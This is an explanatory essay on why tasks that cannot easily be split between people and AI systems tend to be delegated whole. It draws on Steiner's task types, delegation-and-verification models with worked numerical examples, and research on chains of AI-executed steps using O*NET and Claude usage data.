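# Indivisible tasks in human-AI collaboration: who does the work, who checks it and who answers for it

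## What makes a task indivisible

People who work with AI systems often divide the work into parts. The system drafts and the person edits, or the system takes the routine cases and the person takes the hard ones. This suits some tasks better than others. An accounts department with 100 invoices can give 60 to an AI system and 40 to a clerk, who can process them without knowing anything about the other 60. A legal opinion is harder to divide because its conclusion depends on every part of the reasoning, including which facts the lawyer treats as material and how she reads one clause in light of another. If an AI system writes the middle of the argument, the lawyer who signs the opinion has to work through that part again or take it on trust.

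A *task* is a piece of work that someone assigns or takes on as a unit, such as a batch of invoices or a legal opinion. A *step* is the smallest piece that someone could in principle assign separately, such as one invoice or one search for precedents. A task is *divisible* when different parties can do its parts and join them easily. It is *indivisible* when splitting it between a person and an AI system is impossible or does more harm than good.

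In most real cases, a task is indivisible because splitting it takes more effort than it saves. Suppose the lawyer could write one section of the opinion in an hour. If briefing the AI system takes her 25 minutes, and checking its draft and fitting it to the rest takes 45, she loses ten minutes by splitting. A colleague with a good template might brief the system in five minutes and save time overall. Divisibility is therefore a matter of degree and depends on who is doing the work and with what tools.

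### Steiner's classification

In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks partly by whether they can be broken into subtasks. He called a task that cannot be broken up *unitary*. *Task performance*, a set of University of Oregon course notes on Steiner, takes its examples from a rafting trip, where the party can share out the packing but lifting a boat is a single job. With a unitary task, either everyone works on the same thing together or one member does it and the rest become bystanders.

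Steiner also classified tasks by how the members' contributions combine into a result. In an *additive* task, the result is the sum of the contributions, as in a tug of war. In a *disjunctive* task, the best member sets the result, as when one person in a group solves a maths problem. In a *conjunctive* task, the weakest member sets the result, as when hikers keep to the pace of the slowest. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gives these results as Σ*y*ᵢ, max *y*ᵢ and min *y*ᵢ respectively, where *y*ᵢ is the contribution of member *i*. In Steiner's other two types, the group either averages its members' estimates or picks its own rule.

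A task's divisibility is separate from its combination rule. *The Importance of the Social Situation* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016) uses an assembly line as an example of both a divisible task and a conjunctive one. Both descriptions are correct because each worker does a separate part, and the slowest worker still holds up the line.

The best-member rule holds only if somebody recognises the best contribution, a condition that matters a good deal when one of the members is a machine. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the case of a man who buys a horse for $50, sells it for $60, buys it back for $70 and sells it for $80. He makes $20, but in one study only 80% of the groups that considered the correct answer went on to adopt it. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a much wider gap among AI systems. They ran teams of up to 30 copies of a model on grade-school maths problems. A single copy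 was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 copies was right 54.4% of the time, yet voting recovered almost none of the difference. The models were small and had to answer before reasoning, so the scores are no guide to current systems, but the result shows that a group can have the right answer and fail to choose it. When a person is paired with an AI system and the system's answer is better, the person's own attempt adds nothing to the result, and the person can contribute only by judging which answer is better.

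Organisers partly decide how a task combines people's contributions. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that their mapping describes how a system combines contributions, not a fixed property of a benchmark. In *Matching or Crashing?*, Lykourentzou, Antoniou and Naudet (2015) asked groups of five online workers to write a slogan and a television scenario for an invented coffee drink. Some groups had to select one member's version, which made the task disjunctive, while others had to merge everybody's ideas, which made the same task conjunctive. Where people divide a task is also partly habit. In *Object Salience in the Division of Labor*, Raveendran, Puranam and Warglien (2015) report experimental evidence that people tend to divide work by object, even though they could usually divide it in other ways.

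### Four sources of indivisibility

Steiner's unitary tasks are mostly physical, and it is obvious why a piano can't be divided. Office and school work is indivisible for several reasons, which require different remedies.

A task can be indivisible because its parts depend on each other. In a legal opinion, reading one clause differently can force changes everywhere else, so whoever writes one part needs to hold the others in mind. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) studies the same property in whole jobs, and calls a job a strong bundle when its tasks cannot be reallocated independently. A summary of the argument from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance lists three things that can hold such a bundle together: the need to synchronise actions, knowledge that spills over from one task to another, and the joint measurement of outcomes. The first two are forms of dependence.

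Parts of a task can also be logically separate but slow or error-prone to hand over. The *handover cost* is the time and error involved in passing work between a person and an AI system, including instructing it, checking what comes back and working out where one left off. An account manager's replies to a client of ten years are separate emails that different people could write. But a good reply depends on history that is in her head, and writing it down for every email would take longer than answering.

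How much the parts of a task depend on each other, and how hard they are to hand over, both change with technology and organisation. A firm can standardise its opinions so that sections depend less on each other, or keep client histories in files that an AI system can read. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows in a model that AI can regroup the tasks in jobs without automating any of them, just by reducing the loss of context. There are early signs of regrouping in freelance work. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, found that AI-related job postings on Upwork combine tasks that clients less often requested together before generative AI. Their evidence is descriptive and cannot separate the effect of easier handovers from a change in what clients want.

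A different kind of indivisibility arises when an institution sees only the finished product. Suppose a manager asks an analyst to do the analysis herself and leave the formatting to an AI system. If he sees only the report, he cannot tell whether she divided the work that way. This is the joint measurement on the Princeton list. The work may be divisible even though the credit and blame for it are not. The remedy is *monitoring*, which means watching or checking work, whether a person checks an AI system or an institution checks a person. A manager can ask for drafts and logs, which someone then has to read.

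Finally, some tasks are meant to be done by a particular person. A student's practice exercises are the clearest example, since nobody needs the answers. An AI system could do half of them with almost no handover effort, but the student would lose half the practice. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) makes a similar point about an aspiring writer, who is unlikely to get the same satisfaction or value from handing the writing to a machine, however good the text. This kind of indivisibility is a choice. A teacher decides that an exercise is for practice, and no improvement in AI makes that decision right or wrong. She also has to tell the students, because they can't tell from the worksheet whether an exercise is set for practice or for its answers.

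How far people act on such purposes is less clear. Lubars and Tan surveyed about 1,000 online participants on 100 tasks, asking among other things whether they wanted to master the task as well as complete it. They expected people to prefer to keep tasks they were invested in, but after correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no statistically significant link between motivation and how much people preferred to delegate. The test was weak because each version of the survey had only about five answers per task.

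A task can be indivisible for several reasons at once. A student essay has a coherent argument, the teacher receives it as a finished text, and its main purpose is to give the student practice in writing. Better software may make handovers easier, but it wouldn't show the teacher more of how the essay was written or give the student more practice.

### The economists' model of tasks

Most economic research on automation starts from the *task-based model*, in which production is a set of tasks and firms give each one to whichever worker or machine does it at the lower cost. To predict how a new technology will affect an occupation, economists count the tasks in it that the technology can perform. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, call this the workhorse framework of the field and note that it usually assumes the tasks are independent. Under that assumption,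 the model leaves out the order in which people perform tasks and how firms group them into jobs.

The assumption is harmless for the invoices but fails for the legal opinion, and that failure also affects forecasts. An exposure score rates how much of an occupation AI could do, typically by rating its tasks one at a time. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of such measures, a score that treats tasks as independent will systematically misidentify which jobs are at risk. Economists have long had the ideas needed to relax the assumption. As Chin and colleagues recount, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1992 that firms weigh the gains from finer specialisation against the costs of coordinating the specialists. Indivisible tasks are those for which the coordination costs exceed the gains.

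Demirer and colleagues rebuild the model from steps, and their three labels for how a step gets done are useful beyond economics. In *manual* work, a person does the step without AI. In *augmented* work, a person does the step with AI, typically by describing what is wanted and then verifying the output. In *automated* work, the AI system does the whole step without human intervention. In their five-step example, a data scientist manually defines the business question. The AI system then fetches the data, builds the analysis and drafts a report, which she checks before manually presenting the findings. The report step is augmented because she checks its output, while the data and analysis steps are automated because their outputs feed the next step without anyone looking at them. These three steps form a *chain*, a run of neighbouring steps that the AI carries out without a human check between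 them.

"Augmented" can mislead, since it usually suggests a person who does most of the work with some help. Lubars and Tan use a finer scale with four degrees: the person alone, the person leading while the AI assists, the AI leading while the person assists, and the AI alone. A data scientist who asks for a report and approves it is closer to assisting the AI than to leading it.

### Delegation, hidden effort and involvement

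When a task is kept whole, the choice is how to handle all of it rather than who does which part. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) distinguishes three workflows. The worker can do the task manually, give all of it to the AI system and spend effort finding and correcting errors (*verified delegation*), or give all of it to the AI system and accept the output unchecked (*pure delegation*).

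The three can look identical from outside. An opinion that a lawyer wrote over two days and one that she accepted in two minutes may reach the client in the same format, with the same signature. Economists call this problem hidden effort, or moral hazard: an employer wants care and pays for it, but can observe only results, which depend on luck and tools as well as on care. The part of effort most at risk is *discretionary effort*, the care beyond the minimum, which an employer or teacher cannot observe or write into a contract. Hidden effort was a problem long before AI, but AI now lets a worker who withholds effort hand in something complete and fluent.

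*Accountability* means having to explain a result and bear its consequences. It does not transfer with the work. Huang and colleagues describe workplaces in which the AI system carries out the work while the person remains responsible for it. That person may be unable to explain the result. A consequential judgement that an AI system shaped is *unowned* when nobody can give and defend the reasons for it.

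A signature is therefore poor evidence that someone took part. *Meaningful involvement* requires that a person have the information, time, skill and authority to change the result, and use them. A partner who receives a 40-page draft ten minutes before the deadline has the authority and probably the skill, but not the time. A trainee who spots an error but isn't allowed to correct it lacks the authority. It is hardest to establish whether someone used what they had, because a reviewer who read closely and found nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who never opened the file.

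### The claim and its opposite

The hypothesis is that when a person and an AI system cannot split a task, the AI tends to do most of it. It builds on Steiner's two arrangements for a unitary task. In one, both parties work on the whole task together, as when a writer and a chatbot take turns revising a text, but each handover takes time and effort. That makes the other arrangement, in which one party does nearly everything, more likely. If the AI system is fast, cheap and good enough, that party will often be the AI.

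This is an inference, because there is no established literature on indivisible tasks in human-AI work. No study appears to have made the same task easier or harder to divide and measured how much of it people then did. The support comes from models of delegation, experiments on effort in groups and research on how people oversee machines, none of which was designed to answer this question.

The final step of the reasoning is the weakest, because indivisibility does not determine which party does the whole task. If an AI system handles nine parts of a task well and fails at the tenth, and nobody can separate the tenth, the person may have to keep all ten. Similarly, in a model by Garicano and colleagues, AI improves performance inside a strong-bundle job but does not remove the human from it, whereas in a weak bundle it takes over some tasks and narrows the job. Princeton's Bendheim Center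 for Finance gives radiology as the example. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists, but the specialty is now among the best paid and is hiring at record levels. Stated preferences are consistent with this. None of the 100 tasks in a survey by Lubars and Tan drew an average preference for full automation, although the answers date from 2019, when respondents had little experience of systems that could do such tasks whole.

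The two outcomes are partly compatible, because a job is made up of many tasks. A radiologist could keep her job, seeing patients and handling hard cases, while an AI system produces the complete first reading of every routine scan. For any single task, the outcome probably depends on the part that the AI does worst and on whether a client, a court or a teacher insists on a person. A task can therefore stay entirely with people for years because the AI is unreliable at one part, then pass entirely to the AI once it can do that part reliably, without the two ever sharing the work.

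## Why a worker hands over the whole task

When a worker can give an AI system a whole task, she has to decide whether to hand it over and how carefully to check the result. Huang and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem and find that she almost always does best by either doing the whole task herself or delegating all of it. A small change in her skills or in the AI can change which option is better.

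### The model

Suppose an analyst has to write a report that will be either right or wrong. She chooses *d*, the probability that she delegates the report to the AI system, and *s*, the effort she puts into checking it if she does, both between 0 and 1. If she writes the report herself, it is right with probability *w* and takes her effort *C*. If the AI writes it, it is right with probability *a*, and the effort of running the AI is small enough to ignore.

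Checking costs *c*(*s*) and catches an AI error with probability *φ*(*s*), which rises with effort but with diminishing returns. When she catches an error, she writes the report from scratch, at the full cost *C* and with her usual chance *w* of getting it right. A delegated report can therefore end up right because the AI got it right, or because the AI got it wrong, she noticed, and her own version was right. This gives:

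success = (1 − *d*) × *w* + *d* × (*a* + (1 − *a*) × *φ*(*s*) × *w*)

cost = (1 − *d*) × *C* + *d* × (*c*(*s*) + (1 − *a*) × *φ*(*s*) × *C*)

She gains *B* if the report is right and loses *L* if it is wrong, so her payoff is:

payoff = *B* × success − *L* × (1 − success) − cost

In both formulas, *d* only sets how much weight goes on delegating and how much on working by hand. The payoff is therefore a straight line in *d*:

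payoff = *M* + *d* × *G*(*s*)

Here *M* is her payoff from writing the report herself, and *G*(*s*) is what she gains by delegating it and checking with effort *s*. If *G*(*s*) is positive, every increase in *d* helps her, so the best choice is *d* = 1. If it is negative, the best choice is *d* = 0, and if it is zero, all values of *d* are equally good.

*G* is the sum of a gain from handing over and a gain from checking:

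gain from handing over = *C* − (*B* + *L*) × (*w* − *a*)

gain from checking = (1 − *a*) × *φ*(*s*) × ((*B* + *L*) × *w* − *C*) − *c*(*s*)

Handing over the report saves the worker the effort of writing it but changes the chance of success from *w* to *a*. The stakes are *B* + *L* because a correct report, compared with a wrong one, brings her the gain *B* and spares her the loss *L*. Checking takes effort every time but helps only when the AI has made an error and she catches it. She picks the *s* that maximizes the gain from checking, which may be zero.

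The institution's payoff has the same form as the worker's, but with different weights. The institution typically has more at stake in whether the report is right, and it bears only part of the worker's effort, for instance through her pay. Huang and colleagues define *worker quality* as the payoff the institution gets when the worker does what is best for herself. If the institution weighed success, failure and effort exactly as she does, access to AI could never lower her quality, since she would delegate only when it helped them both.

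### A worked example

In the paper's illustrative setting, the analyst is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. She gains 8 from a correct report and loses 6 from a wrong one, while the institution gains 14 or loses 12 and counts 0.3 of her effort as its own cost. Workers differ in two abilities. *Execution efficiency*, β, determines the cost of writing by hand, 5 × (1 − β). *Verification reliability*, α, determines how well a worker finds errors, so that checking at a cost of *s* finds a share *φ*(*s*) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*) of them. Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the effects visible and did not estimate them from data.

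In one example, an analyst with an efficiency of 0.5 spends 2.5 in effort to write a report. Writing it herself gives her 14 × 0.75 − 6 − 2.5 = 2.0 and gives the institution 26 × 0.75 − 12 − 0.75 = 6.75. If she delegates and doesn't check, she gets 14 × 0.65 − 6 = 3.1 and the institution gets 26 × 0.65 − 12 = 4.9. She delegates because she saves 2.5 in effort and loses only 1.4 in expected success. The institution saves 0.75 but loses 2.6, so its payoff falls below 6.4, the lowest quality it accepts.

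Whether the worker checks the AI's work depends on how good she is at checking. If her reliability is 0.15, the benefit to her of even the first bit of checking is only 0.84 times the burden of doing it, and further checking benefits her less, so she doesn't check at all. If her reliability is 1, the best level of effort for her is about 0.68, which catches 58% of the AI's errors and leaves both her and the institution better off than manual work would.

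| Workflow at efficiency 0.5 | Report is right | Worker's cost | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | 75% | 2.5 | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Pure delegation | 65% | 0 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Verified delegation, reliability 1 | 80% | 1.2 | 4.0 | 8.5 |

The weak checker and the strong checker both give the AI the whole report. The strong checker is worth much more to the institution, although the two would have been worth exactly the same before AI, when the job didn't include checking AI output.

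The weak checker in this example knows exactly how often the AI is right and cares about the result, so laziness and bias don't explain her weak checking. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model, in which a person either accepts the AI's answer or works out her own. She should accept whenever the AI's chance of being right is at least her own chance minus the cost of her effort divided by the stakes. For the analyst, that threshold is 0.75 − 2.5/14, or about 0.57. She would therefore accept a report from any AI that is right more than 57% of the time rather than write her own, even though she is right 75% of the time.

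Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people respond to how much their effort pays. Holstein and colleagues asked 180 participants to classify distorted images with AI advice. A bonus for correct independent answers reduced over-reliance when it applied only to images where the AI's confidence was low. This doesn't establish that participants over-relied on the AI to avoid effort, because a bonus could also offset misplaced trust.

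### Abrupt switches

Huang and colleagues prove that the best workflow depends on how fast a worker is and how well she can check. A worker who is poor at checking does the task manually if she is fast and delegates it without checking if she is slower. A worker who is good enough at checking delegates the task and checks the result, and how good she needs to be depends on her speed.

In the example, analysts who are too poor at checking to bother with it switch from pure delegation to manual work at an efficiency of 0.72. An analyst with an efficiency of 0.71 would get 3.05 from writing the report herself and 3.10 from delegating it, so she delegates. An analyst with an efficiency of 0.73 gets 3.15 from writing it herself, so she does. Each is almost indifferent between her two options, but the institution gets 4.9 from the first analyst and about 7.1 from the second.

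Getting better at checking can cause the same kind of drop. At an efficiency of 0.75, an analyst with a reliability of 0.24 prefers manual work, which is worth 7.1 to the institution. With a reliability of 0.26, she switches to verified delegation, with a checking effort of about 0.57. She is slightly better off, but she catches only 23% of the AI's errors, and the value to the institution falls to about 6.3. A short training course in checking AI output could therefore lower the quality of her work if it made her just good enough to delegate.

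The move from pure to verified delegation is more gradual. At an efficiency of 0.5, checking becomes worthwhile at a reliability of about 0.18, and effort then rises from zero without a jump. The institution gets back to 6.4 at a reliability of about 0.32 and matches its result from manual work at about 0.37. Between 0.18 and 0.37, the analyst checks, but the institution would still be better off if she had no AI. Checking effort can jump if a quick glance finds almost nothing and only a careful read finds errors. When Huang and colleagues model detection this way, workers go straight from no checking to a substantial amount.

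Pure delegation also depends on how much effort it takes to start checking. In the example, the first unit of checking takes as much effort as any other. If a first glance took almost no effort and still revealed some errors, every worker who delegated would check a little. In practice, starting often does take effort, because a reviewer has to open the sources and work out what the report claims before she can find any mistakes.

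### When she keeps the whole task

The same reasoning can lead a worker to keep the whole task. She does so when she values the effort saved less than the accuracy lost, and can't check the AI's work well enough to make up the difference. In the example, this describes fast workers who are weak at checking. It would also describe someone who enjoys the work or learns from it, since those benefits offset some of the effort. A student deciding whether to write her own essay faces a similar choice.

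The example also shows how unreliable the AI has to be at one part of an indivisible task before a person keeps all of it. Suppose the AI does nine parts of a report perfectly but gets the tenth right only half the time. Any mistake makes the whole report wrong, so its chance of success is 0.5. The analyst with an efficiency of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.15 would lose about 1 by delegating, so she writes all ten parts. She delegates all ten once the AI gets the tenth part right slightly more than 57% of the time.

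### Who gains and who loses

Huang and colleagues prove which workers become more valuable to the institution under two assumptions. They assume that the institution has more at stake in success than the worker does, after allowing for its smaller share of the effort, and that better checkers catch more errors at the effort they choose. Quality then rises for workers whose verification reliability is above a threshold that depends on their efficiency. It falls for workers who delegate but are below the threshold, and stays the same for those who keep working manually.

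A second theorem compares workers with the institution's minimum standard, which is 6.4 in the example. Without AI, workers with an efficiency below about 0.27 don't meet it. An analyst with an efficiency of 0.2 reaches only 6.3 on her own, but if her reliability is 1, she delegates, checks well and rises to about 8.1. The analyst with an efficiency of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.15 falls from 6.75 to 4.9 with AI. AI can thus bring a slow worker with good judgement up to the standard and push a faster worker with poor checking skills below it.

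The paper concludes that reaching the standard usually takes less effort if a worker gets better at checking than if she gets faster. The analyst at 4.9 would need to gain about 0.17 in reliability. She could instead gain about 0.22 in efficiency, because she would then be fast enough to prefer manual work. The comparison assumes that a unit of either ability takes the same effort to gain, which is hard to assess because the scales are arbitrary.

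Improving the AI doesn't always help either. Take an analyst with an efficiency of 0.75 and a reliability of 0.1. When the AI is right 65% of the time, she works manually and the institution gets 7.1. If a new version is right 70% of the time, she delegates without checking and the institution gets 6.2. The reports get worse because she no longer writes them and the new version is still less accurate than she is.

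This analyst starts delegating when the AI's success rate passes about 66%, and the institution is worse off until the rate reaches about 74%. Above that, unchecked delegation is better than manual work for both of them. The losses in the example therefore occur when the AI is good enough for her to delegate but still somewhat worse than she is. They also grow if she overrates the AI. If she believes it is right 70% of the time when the true figure is 65%, she delegates and the institution gets only 4.9.

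### An application to radiology

Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to real data, using X-ray diagnoses by 33 clinicians. They pick one clinician and 38 cases, and count a case as a success only if the diagnosis matches expert labels on all 14 conditions. Working alone, the clinician succeeded on 44.7% of cases and the AI on 36.8%. The clinician with the AI's output succeeded on 39.5%. From these figures and the time spent on each case, they estimate a verification reliability of about 0.11 and an efficiency of about 0.34. At those values, the model predicts that the clinician would choose manual work.

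This illustrates how to estimate the parameters, and the paper doesn't present it as a test of the theory. The experimenters decided when the clinician saw the AI's output, so the clinician made no choice to delegate that the model could predict. Fitting the model also required adjusting the data. The clinician spent longer on cases with the AI than without it, and the paper subtracts an estimate of the time spent on the interface. It also excludes cases where the AI was right and the clinician was wrong, because the model doesn't allow for a worker who overrules a correct answer. Most importantly for indivisible tasks, a clinician who reads an X-ray alongside the AI's probabilities is combining two opinions, while the model treats this as delegating the diagnosis and then checking it.

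### What the straight line assumes

The all-or-nothing result comes from the straight line in *d*, which stays straight under several changes to the model. In one, Huang and colleagues let the worker repair a faulty report instead of rewriting it, so that a correction takes only 80% of the effort of writing by hand. The results barely change. At an efficiency of 0.5, the reliability at which checking becomes worthwhile falls from about 0.18 to 0.17, and even effortless repairs would lower it only to about 0.14. When repairs are easier, a person who finds errors writes less of the final text, but she is no more likely to write half of it to begin with.

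Adding rounds of checking doesn't change the structure either. If the worker checks in several independent passes, the chance of missing an error is the product of the chances of missing it in each pass. The paper shows that this is equivalent to a single check with a different detection function, or in one case the same function. The model doesn't cover a writer who takes turns with a chatbot, each building on the other's ideas, because it has no term for what she adds.

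Deadlines can push people who would rather do the work themselves into delegating. In the example, if effort is limited to 0.6, only workers with an efficiency of at least 0.88 have time to do the task by hand. Huang and colleagues report that some workers below this level switch to pure delegation. This makes sense if the limit applies to each task. If it applied to average effort over many tasks, as their formula allows, a worker could do some by hand and delegate the rest.

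Although *d* is a probability, the paper also describes it as the fraction of the task that the worker delegates. On that reading, the straight line means that every part of the task is equally hard and equally suited to AI. A clerk with 100 identical invoices should then delegate all of them or none, even though they are easy to divide. So the all-or-nothing result requires only that the parts are alike, not that the task is indivisible.

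A worker may still split a task when the AI handles some parts better than others. If the AI handles 60 of 100 invoices well and 40 badly, a clerk can decide on each invoice separately and delegate only the 60. If the parts of a legal opinion depend on each other, the lawyer can't sort them this way and has to make one decision about the whole, based on how well the AI performs overall.

In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) show that dividing a task between AI and people can be attractive when the task can be split. In their model, a firm chooses how accurate to make an AI system for a task made up of many separate decisions. Greater accuracy saves labour, but each further improvement costs more than the last, so the firm often does best to automate only part of the task and pay people to do the rest. In radiology, for example, the AI might narrow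 the possible findings to a short list and leave the radiologist to choose among them.

Li and colleagues apply this to computer vision and estimate that firms building their own systems could economically automate about 11% of the labour costs of tasks exposed to the technology, mostly through partial automation. But in their model, when many firms share one system and spread its cost, those that adopt it typically automate the large majority of the targeted task. The model also assumes that a firm chooses the system, whereas an analyst usually has to use the AI as it is.

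Splitting a task can also make sense again if the human's and the AI's contributions add together. In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, a doctor's diagnostic accuracy depends on her skill multiplied by her effort, and an AI tool adds a fixed amount to that total. Extra effort has diminishing returns, so the tool makes her last hour of work less valuable and she does less. But her effort falls gradually, and it never reaches zero as long as the first bit of effort is only a slight burden. Agrawal and colleagues also find that full automation may become less attractive as tools improve, because better tools make human judgement more valuable and automation requires specifying that judgement in advance. Their model suits tasks where a little human work improves whatever the AI has produced, so it suits a legal opinion less well if the lawyer has to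 reconstruct the whole argument before she can improve any of it.

Huang and colleagues make partial delegation possible again more directly, by subtracting δ*d*² from the worker's payoff. She then delegates a share *d* = *G*/2δ of the task if *G* is between 0 and 2δ. When they set δ to 0.1, only a narrow band of workers splits the task. Among workers who don't check, those with efficiencies between 0.68 and 0.72 do so. The analyst with an efficiency of 0.5 gains 1.1 from delegating, so she would keep part of the work only if δ were above 0.55.

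The paper describes this extra cost as the friction of using AI for only part of a task. But the cost is largest at *d* = 1, when the AI does everything and there is nothing to combine. A real cost of combining human and AI work would be zero when either party does the whole task and positive in between. It would lower the middle of the line and leave the ends unchanged, so doing or delegating the whole task would beat a split by more than in the original model.

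## How handover costs join separate steps into one block

In the model of Huang and colleagues, every part of a task suits the AI equally well, so a worker delegates all of it or none. Real tasks are uneven, and an AI system may do the first and third steps well but the second badly. Demirer and colleagues show why giving the AI all three steps can still take less time than having a person do the second. Whenever work comes back from the AI, the person has to check it before she continues. If she does the second step herself, she spends time on that step and also on an extra check after the first.

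### The cost of a chain

In the model, production is a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, which takes a known time, or use the AI. Each attempt with the AI takes her *t* minutes to request and check, and it succeeds with probability *q*. She repeats the step until it succeeds, which takes 1/*q* attempts, or *t*/*q* minutes, on average. For example, a step that takes 4 minutes per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time takes 5 minutes on average.

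In a chain, she requests and checks only the last step, and the earlier steps run without her. The output is right only if every step succeeds in the same attempt. If failures are independent, the chance of that is the product of the separate chances, and the expected time for a chain of *n* steps is:

time for a chain = *t*ₙ / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

Each attempt at a longer chain takes no more time to check, but it is more likely to fail. The data scientist who asks for a report spends as long checking each version whether or not the AI also fetched the data, but she has to send the report back more often if it did. A rule of thumb that follows from one of the paper's proofs is to add steps to a chain while its overall chance of success stays high, then start another.

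The time a job takes depends on the order of its steps as well as on how many of them the AI can do. In a job of ten steps, for example, each step might take 5 minutes by hand or 1 minute to request from the AI and check. Suppose the AI always succeeds at five of the steps and succeeds at the other five only 10% of the time. If easy and hard steps alternate, the fastest approach is to use the AI for each easy step separately and do the hard ones by hand, which takes 30 minutes. If the five easy steps come first, the AI can do them as a single chain with one check, and the total falls to 26 minutes. An exposure score that rates steps one at a time would be the same for both jobs.

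Teaching shows the same contrast. A lecturer researches her topic and prepares slides and examples before the class, so an AI system can do all of this together and she can check the result once. A tutor does similar work between questions to a student, so he would have to brief and check the AI repeatedly. Demirer and colleagues expect AI to enter tutoring mainly as a complete AI tutor, once such systems are good enough, rather than as help with single steps.

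The paper uses "hand-off cost" only for the time one worker spends passing work to another, and accounts for passing work between a person and the AI through the checks. But hand-offs between workers have a similar effect. In one example, a firm has three tasks. If passing work on takes no time, it hires three specialists. If the first hand-off takes three times as long as the first task, the firm does better to hire one person for the first two tasks, even though it has to pay her for both skills.

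### A step that the AI does badly

Suppose a task has three steps, A, B and C. The AI succeeds at A and C 90% of the time, and each attempt takes a person 4 minutes to request and check. She can do B by hand in 3 minutes, but A and C take so long by hand that she always uses the AI for them. If she does B herself, the task takes 4/0.9 + 3 + 4/0.9, or about 11.9 minutes on average.

Under the paper's rule, each attempt at the full chain would take her 4 minutes, because she checks only C. For many tasks, though, a person who has seen none of the intermediate work may need longer to judge the result, so the table also shows the full chain with a 6-minute check.

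| AI's success rate at B | Person does B | Full chain, 6-minute check | Full chain, 4-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 11.9 min | 10.6 min | 7.1 min |
| 60% | 11.9 min | 12.3 min | 8.2 min |
| 40% | 11.9 min | 18.5 min | 12.3 min |

With a 6-minute check, the full chain is quicker once the AI succeeds at B more than about 62% of the time. With a 4-minute check, 42% is enough. If B were the whole task and took 4 minutes to check, she would never give it to the AI, because checking even a perfect AI's work would take longer than the 3 minutes she needs to do B herself. In the chain, the AI gets B because it already does the steps on either side. The task-based model treats each step separately, so B would stay with her.

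In a more extreme case in the paper, the first of two steps is short, needs a highly skilled worker and is hard for the AI, while the second is long, needs less skill and is easy for the AI. As the AI improves, the firm at first uses it only for the second step, and costs fall slowly from 18 to about 12.5. Once the AI succeeds about 77% of the time at the second step, and still only about 21% of the time at the first, it becomes cheaper to give the AI both steps and have a single, less skilled worker check the result. The firm accepts the many failed attempts because it no longer needs the highly skilled worker. From there, costs fall steeply towards 2 as the AI improves.

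A small improvement in AI can therefore shift a whole block of work at once, after a long period in which improvements changed little. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, also expects firms to adopt AI in lumps. Automating one task changes the return to automating another, so a firm may adopt several tools together.

These results depend on checks that never fail. In the model, the person recognises every faulty output and keeps trying until she gets a good one, so a longer chain takes more time but never lowers quality. If she caught only 80% of faulty outputs in the earlier three-step task, with a 70% success rate at B and a 6-minute check, about 13% of the finished chains would contain an error, against about 4% if she did B herself without mistakes. The chain would also look even quicker, at 9.2 minutes, because she wouldn't try again after missing an error. An organisation could insist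 on the human step for quality, but its workers would see only the longer time. The two-step case is harder still, because the less skilled worker has to spot errors in work she couldn't have done herself.

The model also assumes that failures are random. But if the AI fails at B because it lacks a fact about the client, it will probably fail again on the next attempt, and repeating the chain only adds more checks.

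### Evidence from Claude conversations

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of the model on O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists about 18,000 tasks in 872 occupations. They treated each task as a step. They identified the steps AI could do from earlier ratings by human annotators, who counted a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Data on which steps people actually did with AI came from Anthropic's Economic Index, which matches conversations with its Claude models to O\*NET tasks. O\*NET doesn't record the order in which people do their tasks, so the researchers asked GPT-5-mini to put each occupation's tasks into the most reasonable sequence.

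The model predicts that AI-executed steps will be next to each other. In the data, unbroken runs of these steps have an average length of 1.45, and occupations have an average of 2.10 runs. Demirer and colleagues shuffled the order of the tasks within each occupation 1,000 times, and separately shuffled the AI labels across all tasks 1,000 times. The real data had longer and fewer runs than almost all of the shuffles. Even so, an average length of 1.45 means that most runs consist of a single task.

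The second prediction is that people use AI less in occupations where the exposed steps are scattered. To measure scatter, the paper merges neighbouring exposed tasks into blocks, then divides the number of blocks plus remaining tasks by the original number of tasks. An occupation with five tasks, two of them exposed and adjacent, scores 4/5, or 0.8. Among occupations with the same share of exposed tasks, those that scored 0.1 higher had a share of AI-executed tasks 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points lower.

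This result is less secure than the first. It holds only when the scatter score also counts tasks that AI could speed up with additional software. Without those tasks, none of the three estimates differs clearly from zero. The regression also adjusts only for exposure under the stricter definition, which leaves them out. An occupation with many software-dependent tasks tends to get a lower score because it has more tasks to merge, so the estimate may partly reflect how much of the work AI can do rather than how scattered those tasks are.

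The third test compares similar steps in different occupations. O\*NET groups its tasks into broader work activities, which gave the researchers 10,708 tasks with a counterpart in another occupation. About 13% of all O\*NET tasks count as AI-executed in the data. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to do a task with Claude for each immediate neighbour they also did with Claude. This difference falls to 5 or 6 points after adjusting for the family of occupations, and to 4 or 5 points among tasks within the same work activity. Tasks two places away make almost no difference after these adjustments, as one would expect if the runs are short.

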